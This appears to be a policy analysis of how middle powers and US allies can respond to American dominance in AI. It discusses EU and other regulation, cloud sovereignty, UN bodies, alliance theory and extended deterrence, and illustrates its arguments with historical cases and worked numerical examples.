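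A European rule can change AI models worldwide or affect only a developer's European business, depending on what it requires. Suppose applying a safety measure everywhere would cost a developer 40 a year, while maintaining a separate European model would cost 100. The developer would apply the measure everywhere. If a rule requires only European paperwork costing 5, customers elsewhere will notice no difference. A developer can also withhold models from Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. Meta later refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

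Europe may gain more from the information these rules produce than from any fines. The Commission's AI Office can request information from developers, evaluate their models and restrict sales. Foreign governments would otherwise need spies to get much of this information. However, the duties apply to models on the European market, so a company that keeps its best model for internal use can avoid most of them.

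### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues examined how far middle powers regulate general-purpose AI. They covered the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, none of which hosts a developer at the frontier. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects:

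- assessing large-scale risks
- testing models and checking claims about them
- prohibitions, and how anyone would notice a breach
- reporting serious incidents.

The researchers also recorded where they had searched and found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

The 101 relevant documents identified contained 382 provisions, of which only 85 (22 percent) were binding. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18. Ten jurisdictions had none of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

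Binding rules seldom reach the companies that build the models. One study found 136 provisions on testing, of which six were binding and four of those required someone to carry out an evaluation. Only two applied to a model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The study's abstract mentions only the EU, but its detailed findings also include South Korea. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious incidents. Britain has 44 provisions and a respected AI Security Institute, but companies choose which models to submit to the institute, which cannot order them to change anything.

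Even the two strictest regimes cover different models. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to the EU's toughest rules but not Korea's. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted demanding laws for developers, but none has passed.

Most of these rules would exist whichever country led in AI. About four in five of the public bodies involved existed before they took on AI duties, and many are applying existing powers to a new product. A financial regulator that tells banks to check their AI suppliers is protecting depositors, and would do the same if the suppliers were Canadian.

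The study provides less evidence about resistance to American power in general. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, as well as subsidies for computing power and domestic models. They chose their jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and based their categories partly on EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. They also coded the text of documents rather than how companies respond to them, although a Japanese expert told them that companies take guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

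### European clouds and technical standards

Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market in 2025, and European companies had about 15 percent. The CLOUD Act, an American law from 2018, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. France's answer is SecNumCloud, a security certificate for sensitive government data that limits non-European ownership of a cloud provider to 24 percent for any single shareholder and 39 percent in total.

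These ownership limits come closest to passing all three parts of the test. France has subsidised its computer industry since the 1960s and would probably do so anyway, but the limits make sense mainly as protection from a foreign government. They also require French ministries to give up some cheaper or better services.

Their effect is smaller than the motive suggests. The French defence company Thales offers and operates a cloud service built on Google's technology. This arrangement makes it harder for an American court to obtain the data, but Thales still needs software from Google. The EU has also struggled to agree on similar rules. An early draft of a European cloud certificate would have reserved its highest level for providers beyond the reach of foreign law, but the drafters dropped this restriction in 2024 after American companies and several member states objected. A Cloud and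 AI Development Act was still a Commission proposal when Schwab and colleagues finished their search in July 2026.

Technical standards rarely amount to balancing, because American companies help write them and benefit from selling one product in many countries. According to the European Parliament, one harmonised standard under the AI Act had appeared by October 2026, covering how AI providers manage quality. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

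A government can still use a standard against foreign companies if it makes the standard compulsory and they cannot easily meet it. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a Chinese encryption standard, WAPI, which foreign companies could get only by working with selected Chinese firms. The United States protested, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

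### The United Nations and China's rival organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who summarise research on non-military AI but do not prescribe policy. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and researchers, with its first two meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

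The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The vote resembles the quarrel over Iraq, but the allies gave up almost nothing by opposing the United States. In 2003 Washington also wanted the UN's approval because it would have made it easier to recruit troops, whereas American companies do not need that approval to train or sell a model. The UN had set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988 and might well have created one for AI whichever country was ahead.

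China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai in July 2025. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China wants to weaken American influence over AI, though it might want to lead such a body even without an American rival. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) notes that China defends many existing institutions while trying, with partial success, to create new ones.

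Belonging to such an organisation would not by itself give a country chips. If China used it to distribute models, training and computing power, members would depend less on the United States but more on China. An African government might accept that trade-off to get lower prices, which would be hedging rather than balancing.

### Brokers and coalitions

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that some middle powers can gain influence by acting as intermediaries between the American and Chinese systems. Since nobody fully understands how large AI models reach their answers, governments increasingly rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules. The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's claims, so a country that both trust could check them or translate between the two countries' rules. Tran calls countries with enough technology and diplomatic freedom to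 do this "technological swing states" and describes three strategies for them.

**South Korea** delays and hedges. It sells many of its memory chips to China, so it obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their factories in China.

**Singapore** cooperates with different powers on different subjects, and offers testing methods and certificates that companies can use in several markets.

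**India** tries to change what governments talk about. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and towards development.

Later events showed the limits of the brokers' influence. In 2025, Washington replaced South Korea's open-ended waivers with annual permission. The American chip rule of November 2026 applied to Singapore despite its reputation for good governance. Tran does not claim that the three governments planned their strategies, and three cases are too few to show how often brokerage works. At best, a broker wins useful exceptions for itself but does not restrain the United States.

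Brookings favours coalitions, which are more ambitious. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that no country can build everything itself and recommends small groups whose members each supply something the others need. For example, French, Israeli, Swedish and American companies specialise in different parts of the technology that uses light to move data between AI chips. Liu calls the goal "balanced interdependence", in which no member has enough leverage to coerce the rest.

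This is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but the example includes an American company, so Washington could disrupt that chain too. In another of Liu's cases, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. A coalition that threatened to withhold a part from the United States might likewise get what it wanted once, then lose the customer and its leverage. It would also have to stop its members from using their leverage on each other, as Japan did to South Korea.

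Shared models would reduce dependence more directly if they were good enough. OpenEuroLLM, a project of about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million. That is less than 0.01 percent of the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a shared frontier model would cost. The project can produce useful models for smaller European languages, but they cannot replace the best American models.

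### How the United States pushes back

Unlike the dominant state in Paul's theory, the United States can easily retaliate against rules on AI and digital services. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened countries with tariffs and restrictions on chip exports if he considered their digital taxes or rules unfair to American companies. In December the US trade representative named Mistral, SAP and other European companies that might face restrictions in retaliation for Europe's treatment of American companies.

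Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes broader pressure from Washington, which signals that countries must urgently choose between American and Chinese technology. It predicts that many states will keep hedging, as they have for decades.

The EU can have power over an American AI developer without having power over the American government. Suppose a developer earns 20 a year in Europe and a European rule would cost it 15. It will comply rather than leave. But if the rule is worth 10 a year to Europeans and Washington can credibly threaten tariffs that would cost them 50, the EU will do better to drop the rule. Such a threat may not be credible, because tariffs also hurt American consumers and Europe can retaliate.

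It is hard to tell how much American pressure contributed to the delays in the AI Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, so the EU also had domestic reasons to slow down. The rules for general-purpose models, which American companies had more reason to dislike, took effect on schedule the next month.

### Can rules give leverage to countries without frontier developers?

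Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht thinks regulation and international institutions do very little to balance American AI power. He argues that the EU would find it politically difficult to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers, and that international agreements cannot bind an American government determined to control its own AI industry. Earlier European technology rules succeeded partly because few people outside the industry paid attention to them, but AI now attracts wider attention. He concludes that middle powers should regulate how people use AI in their own countries.

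Schwab and colleagues reply that this is what most of them already do. Their findings support much of Leicht's diagnosis, since so few binding rules apply to developers. The EU is a partial exception because its market is large enough that most leading American companies have chosen to comply so far. But the AI Office has only been able to fine them since August, and the main test will come when it tries to force a major developer to withdraw or change a model.

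The Latin American campaign against intervention shows that weaker states can sometimes obtain a rule that binds the United States, but the campaign took almost four decades. The AI Act will have taken more than seven years from proposal to full effect. In that time, a 2 to 1 lead in AI that grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, as in one of the earlier examples, would reach about 23 to 1. Although He and colleagues are optimistic about soft balancing and peaceful change, they make an exception for a breakthrough that gives one power a foolproof offensive capability. They think the rapid spread of technology makes such a breakthrough unlikely in the near term.

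Government purchasing could work faster than legislation. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires tests before a system is used and again after a major model update. If several large economies adopted the same conditions, and added a right to keep using a stored model after a dispute, an American company would have a commercial reason to agree. Washington could still forbid it to export the model. The buyers would also lose their influence if the company earned more from using its best models itself than from selling access to them.

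## What do allies fear when one partner dominates AI?

The US government can forbid American companies to export AI models even to countries it has promised to defend. When it cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, British and Japanese users lost them too. These countries already relied on American military protection, and relying on American AI as well strengthens their old fears that the stronger partner will fail them when they need help and that it will drag them into its own conflicts. So far, the events of 2026 give them better grounds for the first fear.

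### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies fear what political scientists call abandonment and entrapment. An ally abandons its partner when it fails to give support that it promised or that the partner expected. It entraps its partner when it drags the partner into a conflict over interests the partner does not share.

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) argued that steps to reduce the risk of being abandoned by an ally tend to increase the risk of being dragged into its wars, and vice versa. If a state backs its ally firmly, the ally has less reason to desert it but may become more aggressive, as Austria-Hungary did with German backing in 1914. If the state keeps its commitment vague, it can restrain the ally by hinting that it might stay out of a war, but the ally may look for other partners and the enemy is less deterred.

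Suppose closer ties would cut a country's risk of abandonment in a crisis from 30 to 15 percent and raise its risk of entrapment from 5 to 15 percent. The country should move closer if abandonment would do it more than two-thirds as much harm as entrapment. Estonia borders Russia and could lose its independence if its allies abandoned it, so it should clearly move closer. Portugal has no such neighbour and could reasonably keep more distance.

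The partner that depends less on the alliance has more bargaining power. Before 1914 France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France tightened that alliance by promising more itself. France had more bargaining power with Britain and could ask the British for a firmer promise instead. Snyder adds that a strong state can depend on its allies indirectly. The United States did not need European armies to defend its own territory during the Cold War, but it did need to keep the Soviet Union from controlling western Europe. Neither side could easily leave, and Snyder thought this was a major reason why NATO's members could safely quarrel so much.

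### What a weak ally pays for protection

James Morrow, in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991), explained why a strong state would protect a weak one that adds little to its strength. The weak state gets security and in return offers concessions, such as military bases or influence over its foreign policy. Equal allies mostly combine their forces, and the arrangement may stop suiting one of them when its strength changes. According to *Literature review* (2011), a blogger's notes on the article, Morrow counted 88 alliances between roughly equal partners and 76 between unequal ones in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The unequal ones lasted longer on average in both centuries.

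Suppose protection costs the patron 20 a year and is worth 50 to the client, and each concession the client makes is worth as much to the patron as it costs the client. Both then benefit if the client makes concessions worth between 20 and 50. If AI lowers the cost of protection to 10 and raises its value to 80, the alliance becomes harder to break, but the patron can demand concessions worth up to 80.

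The exchange could still collapse if AI made the client's concessions less useful to the patron. If long-range drones replaced foreign airfields, for example, the client might give up 10 for every 1 the patron gained. Even if the client gave up the full 80, the patron would gain only 8, less than the 10 it would give up to provide protection.

American allies probably depend on the United States more than they did before the newest AI models existed. A country without these models may have to defend its networks against attackers who have something similar. But the United States may need its allies less as AI takes over work their analysts and translators now do. Anton Leicht told Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to give the Trump administration second thoughts.

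Some allies still have things an AI leader would find hard to replace.

| What the ally has | Why an AI leader wants it | What could end the leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bases and airspace | Aircraft, troops and supplies still have to reach a war | Longer-range weapons, or a willing neighbour |
| Military data | Developers can train models on real radar, sonar and drone recordings | The leader keeps whatever it has copied |
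| Minerals | Chips, magnets and power equipment need them | New mines and refineries, after several years |
| Chipmaking equipment | No American company makes the most advanced lithography machines | A competing machine, probably after many years |

President Trump plays this down. "We don't need their money — we don't need anything," he said of the NATO allies on 24 June. "I just want loyalty." But PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey* also reports that the Pentagon had begun a six-month review of American forces in Europe, which would consider whether those forces had full access to bases and airspace. The allies had been reluctant to get involved in the war with Iran, and the review suggests that their airfields mattered to the United States.

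An ally can use such leverage only if it could bear the consequences of carrying out the threat. The Netherlands could delay approving a new export control on chipmaking machines without endangering itself, but Estonia could hardly close a base to troops it wants there.

### Allied reactions in 2026

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney was on his way to the G7 summit when Anthropic shut off the two models. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026).

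Britain asked for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban, but Washington saw "zero chance" of one, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources, but their accounts agree. Three diplomats told Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that leaders at the summit in Évian-les-Bains discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

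Washington lifted the controls for everyone two weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called Washington's approach volatile, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported both eager and cautious responses. A European Commission spokesperson looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but said that European legislation was not up for negotiation. An Emirati minister wanted trusted partners to help design the controls. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

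NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. American control of the most capable hacking models was a concern ahead of the meeting, according to a Politico report described in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). European Union institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos, which only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate at first. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2026), the allies said they were developing a shared "transatlantic warfighting cloud" and adopting "powerful AI models".

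In Ankara, the Europeans mainly wanted to avoid a public argument with the United States, according to *NATO After Ankara* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian think tank ICDS. The allies Snyder wrote about quarrelled openly with the Americans in the 1980s because they were fairly sure the Americans would stay. The Europeans' caution in Ankara suggests that they are less sure now, though they had Iran and troop cuts to worry about as well as AI.

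Britain had another scare in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister.

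Britain did better in October than in June, perhaps because it was asking for something the Americans could also use. The institute is good at finding dangerous capabilities, and American companies benefit from its tests. Washington also briefed British intelligence on the encryption weaknesses found that year, so Britain kept its intelligence ties while its access to American models came and went.

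### How an ally could be drawn in

Shared military software could make it harder for a country to stay out of a war. If NATO's planned cloud combines radar data from every member, an American operation might use Spanish or Turkish data even if those governments opposed the operation. They could ask for a way to separate their data, but they would have to build and test it before a crisis.

Data centres can make their host countries targets, as when drones struck Amazon's sites in the Emirates. Britain had a similar worry after American bombers arrived in East Anglia in 1948. Winston Churchill warned in 1951 that the American base there had made the country a target for Soviet attack.

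The most common form of entrapment so far has been economic, and it comes from pressure to side with America against China. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China responded by stopping group tours to South Korea and closing most of the Chinese shops run by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. At a February 2026 workshop in Singapore, Jiyoung Ko pointed out that the United States had not stepped in (Xu and Chow, 2026, *CAG Workshop on "Rethinking Alliance Politics in Asia"*). Another participant recalled that when China punished Australia in 2020 for seeking an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, friendly countries took over some of Australia's trade by increasing their own exports to China.

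Chip controls have already exposed the Netherlands to this kind of retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid American restrictions. The Dutch minister denied acting under American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and Honda had to cut car production in North America. The chips were simple, so stricter controls on AI hardware could provoke worse retaliation.

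At the workshop, Songying Fang described a "reverse moral hazard". Patrons usually worry that protection will make their clients reckless. In Fang's account, the United States now tolerates or even encourages risk-taking by its Asian allies because it wants them to do more to contain China. The idea is plausible, but other participants noted that it is hard to test because governments make many of these arrangements in private. Some allies also do not want visible American help in a dispute, since it may provoke China further.

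### Have alliances dragged countries into wars?

Most of the historical evidence on entrapment is about the patron. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined how far alliance commitments had caused the United States to take part in military conflicts since 1948. According to a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, the study covered 188 disputes between 1948 and 2010. Beckley looked for signs that an alliance had put America's reputation at stake, changed its leaders' view of their interests, provoked an enemy or emboldened an ally.

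Beckley found only five possible cases of allies drawing the United States into a conflict: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. The United States had other important reasons to act in all five. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. He blames most American overreach on American leaders defining the country's interests too broadly and underestimating the cost of intervening.

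Five cases out of 188 is less than 3 percent, but many of the disputes were too minor for any ally to matter, and one of the five was Vietnam. Beckley also acknowledges that a study of conflicts cannot show how often alliances prevented one.

Beckley's finding should reassure Americans more than their allies. The United States could stay out of its allies' quarrels because it was the less dependent partner and wrote loopholes into its treaties. Its allies have neither advantage. Beckley notes that American officials often had to cajole allies into joining a fight. South Korea sent more than 300,000 troops to Vietnam over the course of the war, partly to make sure that American troops stayed in Korea. Britain refused to send any, and its alliance with the United States survived. A British government could find it harder to refuse if its own forces relied on American AI models.

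### How often do allies keep their promises?

Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 75 percent of the time. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann put the figure at 50 percent in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018). Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimated it at about two-thirds in a 2025 article.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Leeds's cases end in 1944. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, whose cases run from 1816 to 2003, found that states kept 66 percent of their commitments before 1945 but only 22 percent afterwards. For defence pacts, the kind that matters most to a country like Estonia, the rate over the whole period was 41 percent.

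Researchers also have to decide what counts as a broken promise. In 1914 Italy had a defensive alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral, arguing that Austria-Hungary had started the war. A researcher could count that as a violation or conclude that the treaty did not apply. Chiba and colleagues used different coding rules as well as newer data.

All these figures probably understate how reliable alliances are, because enemies prefer to attack countries whose allies seem unlikely to help. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are firm and would hold 95 percent of the time, while the other 20 are shaky and would hold 40 percent of the time. Overall, 84 percent would hold if tested. But if enemies challenge four of the firm alliances and ten of the shaky ones, only about 56 percent of those tested will hold. NATO has invoked its collective defence clause once, after the attacks of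 September 2001, so the clause hardly appears in the data.

The danger a country faces may affect its reliability as an ally more than its form of government does. Nieman and Gibler, in a guest post for the blog Political Violence at a Glance, report that democracies are no more reliable than other states after accounting for their surroundings, and that allies in riskier environments are more likely to break their commitments. If so, allies may be least reliable in dangerous environments, where countries most need them.

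None of these rates covers access to technology. No defence treaty promised Britain the use of Mythos, so the United States broke no alliance commitment when it cut Britain off. A government that wants to rely on an ally's model in wartime would need a new promise of access, and there is no record of how well states keep such promises.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

The closest precedent is the American decision in 1946 to stop sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had privately agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Congress did not know about that agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which barred the government from giving nuclear weapons information to any other country.

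Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British atomic bomb. It wanted protection against the Soviet Union and influence over the Americans, and it doubted that the Americans would always defend Britain. The project was feasible because British scientists had learned a good deal from their wartime work.

Britain also had some of the leverage that allies have today. It had a claim to half the uranium that it and the United States bought from the Belgian Congo, and the Americans needed the ore. In January 1948, Britain gave up most of its share for two years, along with a wartime right to veto any use of the bomb, in return for limited technical information. The deal restored much less cooperation than the British had hoped for.

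Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. Less than a month later, the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen device, which put Britain behind again. Britain successfully tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1957. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and the United States was more willing to pool its knowledge. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapons information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" by themselves. Only Britain qualified, and the two countries signed an agreement that July.

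Britain thus regained access largely by showing that it could manage without American help, but this took twelve years and did not make Britain independent. It bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines in the 1960s and now depends on American Trident missiles. A country shut out of frontier AI would find it harder to regain access this way. A 1952 bomb remained a formidable weapon for decades, whereas a model that matches today's best may be of little use against models released two years later.

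### The patron's fear of leaks

The Americans had reason to worry about British security. While Congress was debating the McMahon Act, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the wartime project in Canada. In early 1950, when the two governments were again discussing closer cooperation, Klaus Fuchs, who had gone to Los Alamos as part of the British team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. His confession helped end the talks. But Americans had spied for Moscow too, so excluding the British could not have kept the bomb secret.

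Sharing an AI model's files with allies would create a similar problem. If fifteen partners each had a 2 percent chance a year of letting the files leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 percent. Refusing to share helps a leader less when its own security is weak. If its companies had a 20 percent chance of losing the files, cutting off all fifteen partners would lower the total risk from 41 to 20 percent. If the companies' chance were 70 percent, cutting off the partners would lower the total only from 78 to 70 percent. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. If he is right, Washington should worry first about security at its own companies, and then about its allies.

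In June an American official gave another reason for delay, saying that the government was hardening its own national security systems first, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The White House said much the same in September. This is a sensible reason for a head start of a few weeks, but allied networks remain exposed in the meantime.

An ally that uses a model over the internet never holds the model's files. A spy in the ally's government could still misuse the model or read its output, but could not simply copy the files. The risk of theft is therefore a much better reason to deny allies their own copies than to deny them access altogether.

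## Does a decisive AI lead make security guarantees more believable?

A decisive AI lead, one large enough to let the United States defeat any rival with bearable losses, would make it better able to defend its allies. But allies mostly doubt that it would choose to defend them. A lead could make the United States more willing to do so, because it would lose less by fighting, or less willing, because it might no longer need the ally.

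### Why a promise to fight for others is hard to believe

Schelling pointed out in *The Art of Commitment* that no one seems to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. Everyone expects a country to defend its own territory. Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on an ally by threatening to fight for it, so a government has to persuade the enemy that it would enter a war it could avoid.

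Security guarantees are harder to believe when the adversary has nuclear weapons, because the patron would risk its own cities by defending its ally. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) ask whether the United States would risk losing Boston to defend Berlin, or Honolulu to defend Taipei.

A guarantee depends on the patron's ability and will to hurt the attacker. In 1956 the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, but it did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. Schelling thought Western governments held back because the Soviet Union was strong enough that helping Hungary was not worth the risk, whichever side would have suffered more. Hungary had no American guarantee, but a patron with a large AI lead could make the same judgement about an ally.

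Schelling also argued that a patron often makes its promise believable by giving up options. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese coast. They could not easily retreat, so the United States probably had no choice but to help them if China attacked. An AI leader would have more options, some requiring little sacrifice. If Russia seized an Estonian town, Washington could disrupt Russian banks for a week and say it had kept its promise, and Russia might think the town was worth the disruption.

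A patron could instead use AI to remove its own choice about whether to retaliate, for example by programming missile batteries on an ally's territory to fire back automatically. In 1959, Khrushchev similarly told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if American tanks moved on Berlin. An automatic response might be easier to believe, but a false alarm could start a war.

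### The attacker's calculation

Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, describe an attacker that does not know whether the patron will fight. Suppose it gains G if the patron stays out, loses L if the patron fights, and gets nothing if it leaves things as they are. If it thinks the patron will fight with probability q, the guarantee deters it when

q > G ÷ (G + L)

If an attacker would gain 2 if the patron stayed out and lose 6 if it fought, the attacker holds back when it thinks the patron is more than 25 percent likely to fight. If an AI lead lets the patron do three times as much damage, the loss rises to 18 and the threshold falls to 10 percent. A guarantee that most people doubted could then still deter the attack.

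AI may also make the prize more valuable. If it tripled the value to China of taking Taiwan's chip factories away from the United States, G would rise to 6 and the threshold would return to 25 percent.

The lead also affects q, because the patron weighs the ally's value against the cost of fighting. Suppose the ally is worth 4 to the patron, and the attacker thinks the patron's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The patron fights if the cost is below 4, so q is 40 percent.

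| | Ally's worth to patron | Patron's possible cost | Attacker's loss | q | Threshold | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI lead | 4 | 0 to 10 | 6 | 40% | 25% | No |
| Decisive lead, ally as valuable as before | 4 | 0 to 5 | 18 | 80% | 10% | No |
| Decisive lead, ally hardly needed | 0.4 | 0 to 5 | 18 | 8% | 10% | Yes |
| Smaller lead, ally needed less | 1.5 | 0 to 10 | 8 | 15% | 20% | Yes |

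With a decisive lead, a patron can come to care much less about an ally and its guarantee will still hold. In this example, the ally's worth to the patron has to fall by seven-eighths, from 4 to 0.5, before the guarantee fails. The smaller lead in the last row is probably more realistic, because an attacker that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can do the patron great harm. With that lead, the guarantee fails once the ally's worth has fallen by half.

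The numbers are invented, and real allies would not all gain or lose value together. The AI boom has made South Korea's memory chips more important to the United States, but Estonia makes nothing comparable.

### What has made guarantees work

Huth and Russett tested their model on 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the target. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had an advantage in local forces and close economic and political ties with the target. Huth and Russett found no systematic link between success and a formal alliance, the overall strategic balance, nuclear weapons or the defender's conduct in earlier crises. An alliance did make the defender more likely to fight if the target was attacked anyway.

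An AI lead that consists of models and data centres in the United States is more like an advantage in the overall balance of forces than in the local one. Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, a later study of 58 cases, found that deterrence was stronger when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. AI would therefore probably strengthen deterrence most in the forces that would meet the first attack, such as Estonian air defences. But an attacker that used AI to move faster might take what it wanted before Washington decided how to respond.

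Scholars have disagreed sharply about these cases. Huth and Russett later counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of Huth and Russett's cases as real attempts at deterrence, with at most two successes. The two pairs disagreed mainly about how much evidence to require that the attacker meant to attack and the defender meant to fight.

Fearon (2002) argues in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that crises are a misleading sample because a good guarantee prevents most of them. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to attack a country with a strong guarantee. Ninety do nothing, ten make threats, and six of those ten attack. Deterrence fails in 60 percent of the crises, although the guarantee stopped 94 attacks. With a weaker guarantee, 50 might make threats and 20 of those might attack. Deterrence would fail in only 40 percent of the crises,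 but the guarantee would have stopped only 80 attacks.

This may explain why alliances looked useless in the 1984 study. In *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalysed Huth's data with a statistical model in which the attacker tries to predict what the defender will do. They found that alliances, nuclear weapons, trade and arms transfers all affected the outcome. Their model correctly predicted more than 96 percent of attackers' decisions. They too found that an alliance made deterrence more likely to fail once a crisis had begun, and suspect that selection is the reason.

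Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, avoided part of this problem by asking whether countries were attacked at all, instead of looking only at crises. They identified 23 known deployments of nuclear weapons on foreign soil between 1945 and 2000. Having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best protections against attack, but hosting its weapons made no measurable difference. Their summary is based on their article *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), which compares the two as ways of showing commitment. A government that signs a public treaty ties its own hands, while one that deploys weapons spends money it cannot recover.

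The sample is small, at 23 deployments, and nuclear powers may have sent weapons to the places they thought most endangered, which would hide some of the benefit. But the finding suggests that an ally would gain more from a public American promise to defend it than from American AI hardware. This is consistent with the evidence on local forces, since a treaty may deter most attackers and local troops may stop some of the others.

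### Does superiority make a patron bolder?

Nobody has yet been able to test whether an AI lead makes a patron more willing to take risks, but scholars have debated whether nuclear superiority does. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that a state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will accept a greater risk of one and get its way more often. By the same reasoning, an AI lead that reduced the patron's expected losses in a war would raise q.

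Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He reports in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that the side with nuclear superiority achieved its goals 53 percent of the time, while the inferior side did so 15 percent of the time. In many crises neither side succeeded.

In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) object that Kroenig turned 20 crises into 52 observations by counting each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. They also object to how he treated allies. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the Soviet Union got its way even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons. But Kroenig's data also paired the Soviet Union with Britain and France, which had smaller arsenals than it did, so the same crisis produced several cases in which the state with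 more weapons won. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted allies' arsenals together, the effect of superiority disappeared.

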